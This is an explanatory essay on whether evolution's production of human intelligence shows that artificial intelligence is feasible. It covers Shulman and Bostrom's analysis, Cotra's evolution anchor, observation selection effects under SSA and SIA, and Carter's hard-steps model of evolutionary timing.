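# Observation selection, hard evolutionary steps, and the argument from evolution to artificial intelligence

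## The argument from evolution to artificial intelligence

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. According to the evolutionary argument, engineers, who have foresight, can therefore probably produce human-level artificial intelligence too, and in far less time than the hundreds of millions of years that separate the first nervous systems from ours. Roboticists, philosophers and forecasters have put forward versions of this argument since the 1970s, and some have used it to estimate how much computing power a thinking machine would need.

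The argument from evolution has a gap. Only creatures that have evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their home planet, whether it does so on nearly every planet with life or on one in a trillion. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) built their analysis of the argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* around this objection.

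### Moravec's flight and Chalmers's two premises

The roboticist Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, gave an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), which compared artificial intelligence with heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and once people had engines with enough power for their weight, they overtook the birds within a few decades. In Moravec's comparison, computing power corresponded to engine power. He estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times too slow and that the gap might close in ten years. The date was badly wrong, but the argument does not depend on it.

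The comparison rests on Moravec's general claim that evolution and technology search for designs in essentially the same way, by running many trials, selecting the best, and combining successes from different lines. Because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of components, both build in stages, starting with small assemblies. The effort then grows exponentially only with the size of each stage, and roughly in proportion to the number of stages. Moravec concluded that we should not expect to find in nature a device that is too difficult for our technology, and that if we do find a device in nature, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task".

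That last inference assumes that the search used only one planet's resources. If natural selection has run on a vast number of planets and led to intelligence on only a handful, including ours, then the search was much larger than evolution on Earth.

The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises. As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put it, more or less:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
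2. If it did, then humans can produce artificial intelligence before long.

It follows that there will be artificial intelligence before long, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. "Before long" means within centuries, a far more cautious prediction than Moravec's. The conditional premise rests on the idea that intelligent people should be able to do much faster what an unintelligent process has already done.

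Chalmers also listed ways to resist the argument. Evolution may have had supernatural help, depended on processes that no machine can copy, had a history too complex to repeat, or needed "an enormous amount of luck". To deal with these objections, Chalmers added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so anyone who believes that evolution needed extraordinary luck must now reject the premise about what evolution did. Chalmers still thought that premise plausible, but this seems too quick in the case of luck. What we know about biology counts against supernatural help, but very little of it counts against luck, because a one-in-a-trillion accident can consist entirely of ordinary mechanical events.

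### Two reconstructions and the premise they share

Neither Moravec's version nor Chalmers's specifies how engineers would go about the job. Shulman and Bostrom therefore separated two arguments. The *argument from problem difficulty* treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not very hard, whatever method engineers choose:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was "non-hard" for evolution.
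- If it was non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
- So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

Shulman and Bostrom regard the opening premise as well established and are willing to grant the premise about timing. They are more cautious about the inference from what evolution achieved to what engineers can achieve, because it rests on optimism about researchers' skill that needs separate evidence. They add that enough optimism would make the argument unnecessary, since sufficiently clever engineers would succeed even at problems that are extremely hard for blind search. The argument therefore matters most to someone who thinks engineers are roughly as good as natural selection at this kind of search, or somewhat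 better.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* relies on a specific method, the evolutionary or genetic algorithm. Such a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the best scorers with random changes. The argument retains the two premises about evolution and replaces the rest with the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the relevant optimisation that natural selection carried out in our past. If so, engineers could obtain human-level intelligence by rerunning evolution on computers.

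Both arguments need the premise that intelligence was non-hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom explain it by contrasting two hypotheses:

- **Non-hard Intelligence.** Simple, easily found algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains. Most planets with life go on to develop human-level intelligence.
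- **Hard Intelligence.** Workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life ever hits on one.

The figure is deliberately extreme (the observable universe holds something like 10^80 atoms), and many intermediate hypotheses are possible. Each hypothesis also combines a claim about algorithms with a claim about planets, and one can be true without the other. If the great stroke of luck on Earth was the origin of complex cells, for example, intelligent life would be very rare, but artificial intelligence would be no harder to build, because engineers run their machines on electricity and do not need to reinvent the cell. Luck threatens the evolutionary argument only if evolution needed it to find something that engineers must also find.

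### The cost of running evolution again

Whether evolutionary algorithms could produce artificial intelligence soon depends partly on how much evolution they would have to simulate. In their 2012 estimate, Shulman and Bostrom counted only nervous systems, on the view that the insights relevant to artificial intelligence lie there. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is a generous assumption, insects would have 10^24 neurons in total. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at a time. Humans add very little to this total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

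The next quantity is the computation needed to simulate a neuron, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) per second. A very simple model takes about 1,000, a realistic electrical model about 1.2 million, and a detailed model with many compartments 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Models that lump neurons together might need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year of computing, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life. Shulman and Bostrom's total is 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure is the product of 10^25 neurons, a speedup of 10^9, and 10^10 operations per second for each neuron. The least demanding model they mention gives 10^34 rather than 10^31, but three orders of magnitude make little difference here.

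The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years, so a century at that pace would add about fifteen orders of magnitude, just enough to reach the bottom of the range.

Engineers could avoid much of nature's waste. Natural selection on Earth often did not favour intelligence, and much of it went into contests between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no way to tell which. They doubted that the savings would be enough, so they relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

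All these figures assume that one Earth's worth of evolution is sufficient. Suppose instead that each complete run, from the first neurons onward, has only a probability *p* of ending in human-level intelligence, and that the runs are independent. The expected number of runs up to the first success is

*p* + 2(1 − *p*)*p* + 3(1 − *p*)²*p* + … = 1/*p*.

If one run takes an amount of computation *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, the whole search is expected to take *C*/*p*. That is twice *C* if *p* is one half, and a million times *C* if *p* is one in a million. If *p* is 10^-1000, no physical computer could do that much computation. We can estimate *C* roughly from the history of life on Earth, but we can't infer *p* from the fact alone that this history produced us, because we would be here to observe it whatever *p* was, as long as it was above zero.

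Ege Erdil raised the same correction in an online discussion, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, and the replies suggest that 1/*p* may be too large. John Schulman, a machine-learning researcher, objected that many separate runs are much less useful than a single longer run. Erdil later worked out how much this could matter. If intelligence requires *n* improbable steps in sequence, the chance of completing them within a short time *T* grows as *T^n*. A run *k* times as long therefore has about *k^n* times the chance, and reaching fair odds takes a run only about (1/*p*)^(1/*n*) times as long. Erdil took *p* to be 10^-20, a rough figure based on the economist Robin Hanson's model of how thinly civilisations are spread through space. The run would then need to be about 100 times as long if there are ten steps, and 10^20 times as long if there is only one.

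This does soften the difficulty, but it relies heavily on Hanson's model and assumes that a stalled run can still succeed if given more time. If an early accident has permanently closed off the route to intelligence, the only remedy is to start over, and the expected number of runs returns to 1/*p*.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Erdil criticised a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. To estimate when it would become affordable to train a "transformative" AI system, one with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, Cotra estimated the computation required from six comparisons with biology. The most conservative is the evolution anchor. Cotra explained in an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), that evolution searched extensively to arrive at a baby's ability to learn, and that engineers may have to repeat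 all of that search.

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) explain Cotra's calculation in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. It multiplies about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by an average population of 10^21 animals and by 10^4 operations per second for each animal, about what a nematode worm's nervous system performs. The product is a total of 10^41 operations. Shulman and Bostrom give speeds instead, which over a year would amount to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations, so Cotra's figure is towards the low end of their range. Cotra treated the figure as a soft upper bound. Sempere (2022) points out in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that Cotra gave it only 10% of the weight in the final forecast.

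Sempere objected that the anchor counts the computation done by brains but leaves out the environment in which they evolved. How much this matters depends on how detailed the environment has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running an environment for a billion years on the hardware used for a video game or a weather model would add at most about 4 × 10^29 operations, which is negligible compared with the anchor's 10^41. Another critic whom they cite estimates that simulating every atom would take 10^60 operations.

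The calculation also omits selection effects. None of its three numbers accounts for planets where evolution failed, so 10^41 is the computation needed for one successful run, which in effect sets *p* to 1. Ahuja and Schmidt, drawing on Erdil, estimate that correcting for this would raise the anchor by zero to six orders of magnitude, to between 10^41 and 10^47. They would make no correction if the abilities that matter arose recently and too quickly to have needed great luck. Without a reason like this to think that *p* is not small, the anchor is not an upper bound.

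Cotra's headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks much too late, as Scott Alexander concedes in the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). That judgement concerns the forecast as a whole and does not establish how large *p* was.

### Likelihood ratios and the mousetrap

Could anything we observe tell us about *p*? Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the one than under the other. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence *E* if hypothesis *A* is true, divided by its probability if *B* is true. Bayes' theorem then gives the new odds:

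P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)].

A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of *A* against *B* by ten. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even when the evidence is exactly what *A* predicts, because *B* predicts it just as well.

We can easily get the ratio wrong if we forget how the evidence reached us. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the physicist Brandon Carter illustrates this with a barn that is losing wheat. Mice and rats seem equally plausible culprits. Someone sets a trap, and the first animal it catches is a mouse.

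Suppose nine in ten of the animals in the barn are mice if the mouse theory is right, and one in ten if the rat theory is right. If the trap catches either animal equally well, catching a mouse has a likelihood ratio of 9, which moves the odds from even to nine to one in favour of the mouse theory. But if the trap is too small for a rat, whatever it catches will be a mouse on either theory, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay even. (Carter allows one exception. If mice were very rare, the trap would probably have stayed empty, so the catch would be evidence.) The general rule is to use the probability of a result given all the conditions that had to hold before anyone could observe it, and Carter points out that our own existence is one of those conditions.

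An observation selection effect is a bias of this sort that arises because nobody can observe a situation that contains no observers. It is stricter than the bias in the mousetrap example, because the barn's owner could have found an empty trap and learned something from it, whereas a planet where intelligence failed to evolve has nobody to observe it. Moravec's comparison with flight hides this difference. People could presumably have evolved on a planet without birds or bats, so the existence of those animals is some evidence that flight is not very hard to evolve. But people could not have found themselves on a planet where human-level intelligence had never evolved.

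## Why our existence does not show that intelligence evolves easily

We need a further assumption to work out what we should expect to observe if a theory about planets is true. Shulman and Bostrom begin with the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that one should reason as if one were randomly selected from a set of observers, called one's reference class. This class might be all humans or all intelligent beings.

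A thought experiment called God's Coin Toss illustrates the self-sampling assumption (SSA). God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this setup, and you see that the number on your door is 10 or lower. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

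Before you learn your room number, the probability of heads under SSA is still one half, because everyone in the reference class is in your position however the coin fell. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. This was certain if the coin landed heads, since all ten people are in those rooms, but had a probability of 1/100 if it landed tails, since only ten people in a thousand are. The likelihood ratio of 100 raises the probability of heads to 100/101.

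Under SSA, we reason as though we had been drawn at random from a pool of observers, which needs defending because no such draw took place. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, defends the rule with an argument from cosmology. On the standard theory, if space is flat or open and has the simplest shape, the universe is infinite. In an infinite universe practically every possible observation occurs somewhere, if only because some brain assembles itself by chance and hallucinates it. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the big bang at about 2.7 kelvin. A rival theory that put it at 3.1 would still imply that somebody, somewhere, gets a reading of 2.7, so the mere existence of such a reading can't count against the rival. Our own reading can, because on the rival theory only a tiny fraction of observers would see that figure, and SSA lets us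 treat that fraction as a probability. This is a good reason to adopt some rule of this kind, but not necessarily SSA, since other rules could also let us use our reading as evidence.

### Intelligence and echolocation

Suppose we start with even odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, and take evolved intelligent beings as the reference class. Such beings live on most planets with life if Non-hard Intelligence is true, and on 1 in 10^1000 of them if Hard Intelligence is true. Under either hypothesis, all of these beings live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the observation "my planet produced intelligence" has a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay even.

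The feeling that our existence must favour easy evolution comes from treating Earth as a random draw from all planets with life. If it were one, the probability of finding intelligence here would be more than one half under Non-hard Intelligence and 10^-1000 under Hard Intelligence, so finding it would settle the matter in favour of Non-hard Intelligence. In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts this view with the alternative by asking whether Earth is typical of planets or only of planets with civilisations. We study Earth because we live on it, not because we picked it at random and then discovered that it had intelligent life.

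Like flight, echolocation (the sonar of bats and dolphins) differs from intelligence because observers could have found themselves on a planet without it. Shulman and Bostrom suppose we start with two equally likely hypotheses, that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like us or that it exists on all of them. Finding it on Earth shifts the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the second.

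Sonar and intelligence both evolved within four billion years, but under SSA only the appearance of sonar is evidence that the trait evolves easily. It shows that echolocation is easy to evolve on a planet that already has whatever observers require, such as nervous systems, but not how hard those requirements were to meet. Among the many possible requirements, Shulman and Bostrom mention the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems, the layout of the Solar System and even the laws of physics. Any of these could have been extremely improbable, and our existence would look the same to us.

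Others had made the point about the origin of life decades earlier. The biologist Francis Crick discussed it in 1981 and proposed calling the mistaken inference "the statistical fallacy". Carter, who quotes Crick, compared the hypothesis that life is common on habitable planets with the hypothesis that it is very rare. The first planet we could study, our own, was bound to have life on it, so life on Earth is not evidence for either hypothesis over the other. Finding life on a second habitable planet, chosen at random, would be evidence that it is common.

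### How large the universe must be

This neutral verdict holds only if the universe has enough planets for intelligence to evolve somewhere despite low odds on each one, because only then would the selection effect keep us from noticing those odds. If Hard Intelligence were true and the universe held only one planet with life, there would almost certainly be no observers, so our existence would count very heavily against the hypothesis. In *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of the book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom writes that our existence counts against theories on which intelligent life was unlikely to exist on even one planet in the universe.

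The condition is easy to put into numbers. Suppose *N* planets have life and each has an independent chance *p* of producing intelligence. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*),

where *Np* is the expected number of successes and the approximation holds when *p* is small. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, use this formula to count civilisations. At *Np* = 1 the probability is 63%, and at *Np* = 3 it is 95%. When *Np* is far below 1, the probability is roughly *Np* itself. So observers probably exist somewhere only if *Np* is about 1 or more.

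Baak and Snoek put the number of stars in the observable universe at about 2 × 10^22. Suppose, far too generously, that every star has one planet with life. If *p* is one in a trillion, we should expect 20 billion civilisations, and even at *p* = 10^-22 we should expect two. The observable universe is therefore large enough for the selection effect to hide very long odds against intelligence evolving on a given planet. But it is not large enough if *p* is 10^-1000. *Np* is then 2 × 10^-978, so if nothing existed beyond the observable universe, our existence would favour Non-hard Intelligence by almost 10^978 to one.

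The astronomer Michael Hart put the chance that the right molecules would collide to form a short self-copying strand of DNA at no better than 1 in 10^3,000. Bostrom explains in *Anthropic Principles*, another chapter of the same book, that even if the odds were longer, life would be practically certain to arise somewhere in an infinite universe with infinitely many suitable planets.

But we don't know that the universe is infinite, and Shulman and Bostrom do not spell out how this affects the argument. Let *q* be our probability that the universe contains enough planets with life (at least 10^1000 or so), and suppose that this is independent of how hard intelligence is to evolve. The probability that anyone exists is then about *q* under Hard Intelligence and close to 1 under Non-hard Intelligence, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1/*q* in favor of Non-hard Intelligence. Given that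 we exist, someone who is 50% confident that the universe is big enough should double the odds of Non-hard Intelligence, and someone who is only 1% confident should multiply them by 100. So our existence is some evidence for Non-hard Intelligence, but the shift is small for anyone who gives substantial probability to an infinite universe.

### Which observers to count

SSA does not specify the reference class, and the choice can change the answer. In God's Coin Toss, suppose the class includes only people who have discovered that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone in it is then in your situation whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at one half. Likewise, if we counted only observers who have found echolocation on their planet, finding it on ours would not be evidence about how easily it evolves. If each of us counted only creatures with exactly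 our own memories and observations, SSA would be useless, because nothing we saw could favour one theory of an infinite universe over another, and SSA was supposed to solve that problem.

A very broad reference class causes the opposite problem. Suppose it includes every animal with a nervous system. Under Hard Intelligence, almost all the animals in the universe live on planets that never produce a civilisation, so finding oneself a member of a civilisation would be vastly more probable under Non-hard Intelligence. The neutral verdict therefore depends on excluding other animals from the reference class.

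Bostrom argues for excluding rocks, bacteria and plants from the reference class, and for including people whatever their sex, genes or social status. Crows and chimpanzees fall somewhere between these cases. We can't exclude them just because we know we are not crows, since the make-up of the class still affects the probabilities. The best reason for leaving them out is probably that a crow cannot consider the two hypotheses, so nobody weighing those hypotheses could have been a crow. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about how to apply SSA and does not follow from SSA itself.

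Shulman's slides avoid part of the problem by sampling planets with civilisations instead of individual observers. Bostrom points out that this gives the same results only if all civilisations contain the same number of observers. For instance, the two methods could give different results if planets where intelligence evolves easily also tended to have larger populations.

### Whitmire's objection

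Daniel Whitmire of the University of Arkansas believes that the argument rests on a mistake about evidence. He made this case in *Abiogenesis: the Carter argument reconsidered* (2023) and developed it in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025). Both papers are about the origin of life, but the reasoning would apply equally to intelligence.

According to Whitmire, Carter gives life on Earth a probability of 1 under both hypotheses because we already know that it exists. By that standard no known fact could ever support a theory, yet an oddity in Mercury's orbit supported general relativity even though astronomers had known about it long before Einstein published the theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Similarly, if a coin has landed heads three times, we would have to assign that result a probability of 1 whether the coin was fair or not. The remedy is to ask how probable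 the evidence was before the event, which is 1/8 for three heads from a fair coin.

Whitmire applies the remedy to the young Earth. Before life began, Earth was a lifeless planet like others of its type. It was very likely to acquire life if life starts easily, but had a probability below 1/10 of doing so if life starts with difficulty. If we initially consider these two hypotheses equally probable, the fact that Earth acquired life raises the probability that life starts easily to about 0.91 or more.

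The closest analogy in the paper is the reader's conception. Suppose couples who use no contraception have a 0.85 probability of conceiving in a year, couples who use it have a 0.01 probability, and the two kinds of couple are equally common. Your existence then makes it 99% probable that your parents were not using contraception. This answer is clearly right, and it seems to show that one's own existence can be evidence.

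Whitmire is right about old evidence, but the likelihoods of 1 come from a selection effect, not from knowing the result. When Carter's mousetrap is too small for a rat, the probability that the first catch will be a mouse is close to 1 on either theory, even before anyone looks inside. The coin tosses involve no such effect, because if the coin had landed tails, someone would have seen tails.

The conception example agrees with SSA. Some couples use contraception and others don't, but most of their children were conceived without it, so a random person probably was too. The hypotheses about life are different because each applies to all planets like Earth, with life starting easily on all of them or with difficulty on all of them. Whitmire also offers a version of the analogy in which conception is either easy or hard for humans in general. But under either hypothesis in that version, everyone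 who exists is the child of a couple who succeeded, so the original example no longer supports the conclusion.

We can also accept Whitmire's old-evidence method and ask what was probable before life began. Earth became "our planet" only because observers evolved here, and if they had evolved elsewhere they would be asking the same question about a different planet. The relevant event is therefore that some planet would produce observers, which was almost certain on both hypotheses in a large enough universe. This method therefore gives the same condition on *Np*.

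Baak and Snoek's calculation illustrates this. They endorse Whitmire's objection, but they count civilisations across the whole observable universe. They conclude, with 95% confidence, that the expected number of communicating civilisations there is above 0.051, since with any smaller number the chance of even one civilisation would be less than 5%. This is a lower limit on *Np*, not on *p*. The calculation also assumes that no planets beyond the observable universe had a chance to produce us. Whitmire's argument has not persuaded every researcher. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) still treats the selection effect as an obstacle to any inference from life on Earth.

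### The self-indication assumption

A conclusion like Whitmire's does follow from another principle, the self-indication assumption, which Whitmire mentions in passing and calls controversial. Under this assumption, one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Like Shulman and Bostrom, we use "SIA" for the combination of this assumption with SSA. To apply SIA, one multiplies the ordinary probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it whose situation is indistinguishable from one's own, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

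In God's Coin Toss, SIA makes tails 100 times as probable as heads before you look at your room number, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Discovering that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even. The choice of reference class also matters little under SIA. A wider class has more members, which increases the weight SIA gives to a hypothesis, but observers like you make up a smaller share of the class, and the two effects cancel.

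Shulman's slides support the rule with the example of a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one random phone number if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as probable as heads. That inference is uncontroversial, but the comparison is imperfect because you would still have existed if the phone had not rung, and could have noticed that it didn't.

Applied to evolution, SIA gives an extreme verdict. We should expect 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us under Non-hard Intelligence, so SIA multiplies its odds by 10^1000. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, Shulman and Bostrom note, someone who accepts SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. (In an infinite universe both hypotheses imply infinitely many such observers, so SIA needs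 some further way of comparing them, such as the number per unit of space.)

SIA favours the hypothesis that intelligence takes billions of years to evolve but does so fairly reliably, over the hypothesis that it evolves quickly. This is because SIA counts only observers who see what we see, and we see that we evolved about 4.5 billion years after our planet formed. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, there would be more civilisations but fewer late ones like ours.

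We also see no sign of aliens. If civilisations were common and tended to spread, one of them might have settled Earth before we could evolve. Robin Hanson calls the combination of obstacles that must prevent this the Great Filter. SIA favours explanations that put the obstacles after the evolution of intelligence, such as interstellar travel being practically impossible, because they allow many young civilisations to exist without seeing any others. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even an initial credence of 0.1% in such explanations would be enough for them to displace the idea that intelligence is extremely rare. Katja Grace argues that this creates a problem for the evolutionary argument, because a very powerful AI ought to be good at overcoming obstacles to space travel, so SIA may count against our ever building one.

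The possibility that we are living in a computer simulation complicates the argument further. If advanced civilisations could run enormous numbers of simulated people with our experiences, SIA would turn even a small initial credence that we are simulated into near certainty. SIA would then favour civilisations arising often enough to claim most of the resources for running simulations, but making intelligence still more common would add few simulated people. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but still makes the probability of Hard Intelligence negligible.

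Many people find this hard to accept, because how easily brains evolve is a question about biology, and SIA answers it with almost no biology. Shulman calls it "almost an a priori argument". Reaching empirical conclusions with so little evidence also causes trouble in the case of the Presumptuous Philosopher, which *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom*, an online summary, describes. Physicists have narrowed their search to two theories, one with a trillion trillion observers in the universe and the other with a trillion times as many. The philosopher tells them not to bother with an experiment, because SIA already makes the more populous theory a trillion times as probable. Worse, under SIA, anyone who gives any initial credence to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

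Defenders of SIA can reply that every rule in this area has strange consequences. Without SIA, SSA leads towards the Doomsday Argument, which infers from our early position in human history that humanity will probably not last long. SIA cancels that inference exactly. A reader in the discussion *[Link] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* blamed the certainty about infinite worlds on careless use of infinity rather than on SIA. This reply works less well for the Presumptuous Philosopher, whose two theories are both finite, and a defender has to accept that the philosopher is right. Someone who accepts this can consistently accept SIA's verdict on evolution too, and has little further need of the fossil record. Anyone who thinks the record should carry more weight has to reason without SIA, as Shulman and Bostrom do when they turn to the details of Earth's history.

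## The hard-steps model and the timing of evolution

Without SIA, our existence leaves the odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence roughly unchanged. This removes one reason for thinking that intelligence evolves easily, but gives no reason to think that it is hard to evolve. Carter went further in the 1983 paper that contains the mousetrap, arguing that when we evolved is evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve.

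### Three timescales

Carter's argument compares three lengths of time. The first is the expected time, which is the average time a civilisation like ours would take to evolve if a planet like Earth stayed habitable indefinitely. Nobody knows its value. The second is the time evolution took on Earth, about 4 billion years. The third is the habitable window, *T*, which is how long Earth can support life. Carter equated it with the Sun's stable lifetime of about 10 billion years.

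Evolution therefore took up a good part of the window, and Carter thought the similarity between the two lengths of time needed an explanation. Evolution is slow because living things are complex, while the Sun burns for so long because gravity is weak. These causes are unrelated, so there is no reason why the expected time for evolution should be similar to the length of the window.

If the expected time were much shorter than the window, we should have arrived much earlier, and Carter could think of no reason for such a long delay. If the two were about equal, that would be a coincidence between unrelated processes, which is improbable before we look at any evidence. If the expected time is much longer than the window, most planets never produce a civilisation. The few that do must succeed before the window closes, and very early successes are rarer still, so most civilisations find, as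 we do, that evolution took a substantial fraction of the time available.

Our arrival date is strong evidence against very fast evolution, but it doesn't favour "much longer" over "about equal". Suppose intelligence requires a single random event, *T* is 10 billion years, and we look only at planets where the event happens in time. If the expected wait is 100 million years, an arrival at around 4 billion years is some 10^15 times less probable than if the wait is enormously long. If the expected wait is a billion years, it is five or six times less probable. But with an expected wait of 4 billion years, the probability is practically the same as with a wait of a trillion. Carter's case against "about equal" therefore rests entirely on the prior improbability of a coincidence.

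The probability of the coincidence depends on how widely we spread our initial beliefs about the expected time. Suppose it could be anything from 10^5 to 10^25 years, with every tenfold range equally probable. One of these ranges runs from 1 to 10 billion years, and fifteen lie above it. If the timing rules out everything shorter, the odds are 15 to 1 that the expected time exceeds the window. If we had stopped at 10^11 years, the odds would be even. Whitmire, who rejects Carter's reasoning about the origin of life, defends the premise about unrelated timescales with an example from physics. Of roughly 3,000 known radioactive nuclides, only 38 (1.3%) have a half-life within a factor of ten of Earth's orbital period. We know that half-lives vary enormously, but we are assuming a similar spread for the expected time of evolution, which is reasonable given how little we know.

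### Deriving the power law

Carter calculated that even in a slow-breeding species like ours, natural selection acting on advantages of about 1% could produce major changes in a few thousand generations, or less than 100,000 years. Evolution took tens of thousands of times longer to produce humans than it would have if selection had steadily favoured changes in our direction. But selection favours whatever helps at the moment, so Carter modelled the route to intelligence as a set of required changes, each of which has to wait for the right circumstances.

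Eyes should evolve quickly, because even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere. Wings take longer, because a half-formed wing is usually a burden, and freely turning wheels seem never to have evolved. To work out whether a planet will produce intelligence in the time available, we can ignore any required change that is almost certain to happen by then and consider only the rest, which are called the hard steps.

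Suppose there are *n* hard steps, and each has the same constant chance *r* of happening per unit of time. The probability that a given step has happened by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*). If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them have happened is

(1 − e^(−*rt*))^*n* ≈ (*rt*)^*n*.

The approximation holds when *rt* is small, because e^(−*rt*) is then very close to 1 − *rt*. Erdil used this power law to estimate how much longer a simulated run of evolution would need to be. If the steps have different rates, the product of those rates replaces *r^n*, and if they must happen in a fixed order, we divide by the number of possible orders. In either case the probability still grows as *t^n*.

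Observers can find themselves only on planets where all the steps happened within *T*. Among those planets, the proportion that had finished by time *t* is

(*rt*)^*n* / (*rT*)^*n* = (*t*/*T*)^*n*.

The average finishing time is therefore

∫₀^*T* *t* · (*n* *t*^(*n*−1) / *T^n*) d*t* = *nT*/(*n* + 1),

which leaves an average of *T*/(*n* + 1) before the window closes. With one hard step, intelligence appears halfway through the window on average. With nine, it appears when 90% of the window has gone.

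The rate *r* has cancelled out, so the date of our arrival is evidence about the number of hard steps but not about how hard they were. A single step with an expected wait of ten windows succeeds on about one planet in ten, and one with an expected wait of 10^1000 windows succeeds on about one planet in 10^1000, but the resulting civilisations appear at practically the same dates in both cases. Carter's argument is therefore evidence that the odds were against us, but not about whether they were merely poor or as extreme as in Shulman and Bostrom's example.

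### From two steps to several

With a 10-billion-year window, we have about 6 billion years left. One hard step would leave 5 billion on average, two would leave 3.3 billion, and three would leave 2.5 billion. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within the first 4 billion years is 0.4^*n*, or 40% for one step, 16% for two and 6% for three. Carter concluded that there was at least one hard step and probably no more than two. He suggested the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as candidates. AI engineers can do without the genetic code, but if the breakthrough in the brain was improbable, they may have to find it too.

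The low number surprised Carter, who had expected dozens of steps because the fossil record seems to show an important advance, such as the placenta, every hundred million years or so. Perhaps, he thought, some unforeseen change in the climate would have ended the time available for evolution long before the Sun burned out. Or perhaps most of these advances were easier than they look, or unnecessary. He preferred to think that many were unnecessary, since he saw no obvious reason why egg-laying animals could not have built a civilisation.

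Later research shortened the estimated window. The Sun grows brighter as it ages, and climate models indicate that Earth will become too hot for complex life in roughly a billion years, so Shulman and Bostrom use a window of about 5.5 billion years. If 1.1 billion years remain, evolution has taken 4.4 billion, or 80% of the total. With four hard steps, the average time remaining would be 5.5/5 = 1.1 billion years, which matches what we have. With seven steps, 0.8^7 = 21% of civilisations would arrive as early as we did (a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson), so seven is still quite plausible. The share falls to about 1% with twenty steps and two in ten billion with a hundred.

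This upper limit helps the evolutionary argument. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the selection effect could not account for hundreds or thousands of lucky breaks spread evenly over the last few billion years. Between a handful of hard steps, evolution must have proceeded at its ordinary pace. Built-in delays make the limit stricter. If, for example, 2 billion years had to pass before the atmosphere held enough oxygen for the next step, the steps had only 3.5 billion years available and took 2.4 billion, which lowers the 21% for seven steps to about 7%.

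### Picking locks against the clock

The evolutionary steps that took longest were not necessarily the hardest. *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) illustrates this with an example in which you have one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials with ten digits each, so the expected times to open them are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You would open all five within the hour in only about one attempt in 10,000.

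In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take an average of 0.0096 and 0.075 hours, close to their usual times. The third takes 0.20 hours. The fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other. On average, 0.24 hours remain at the end. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

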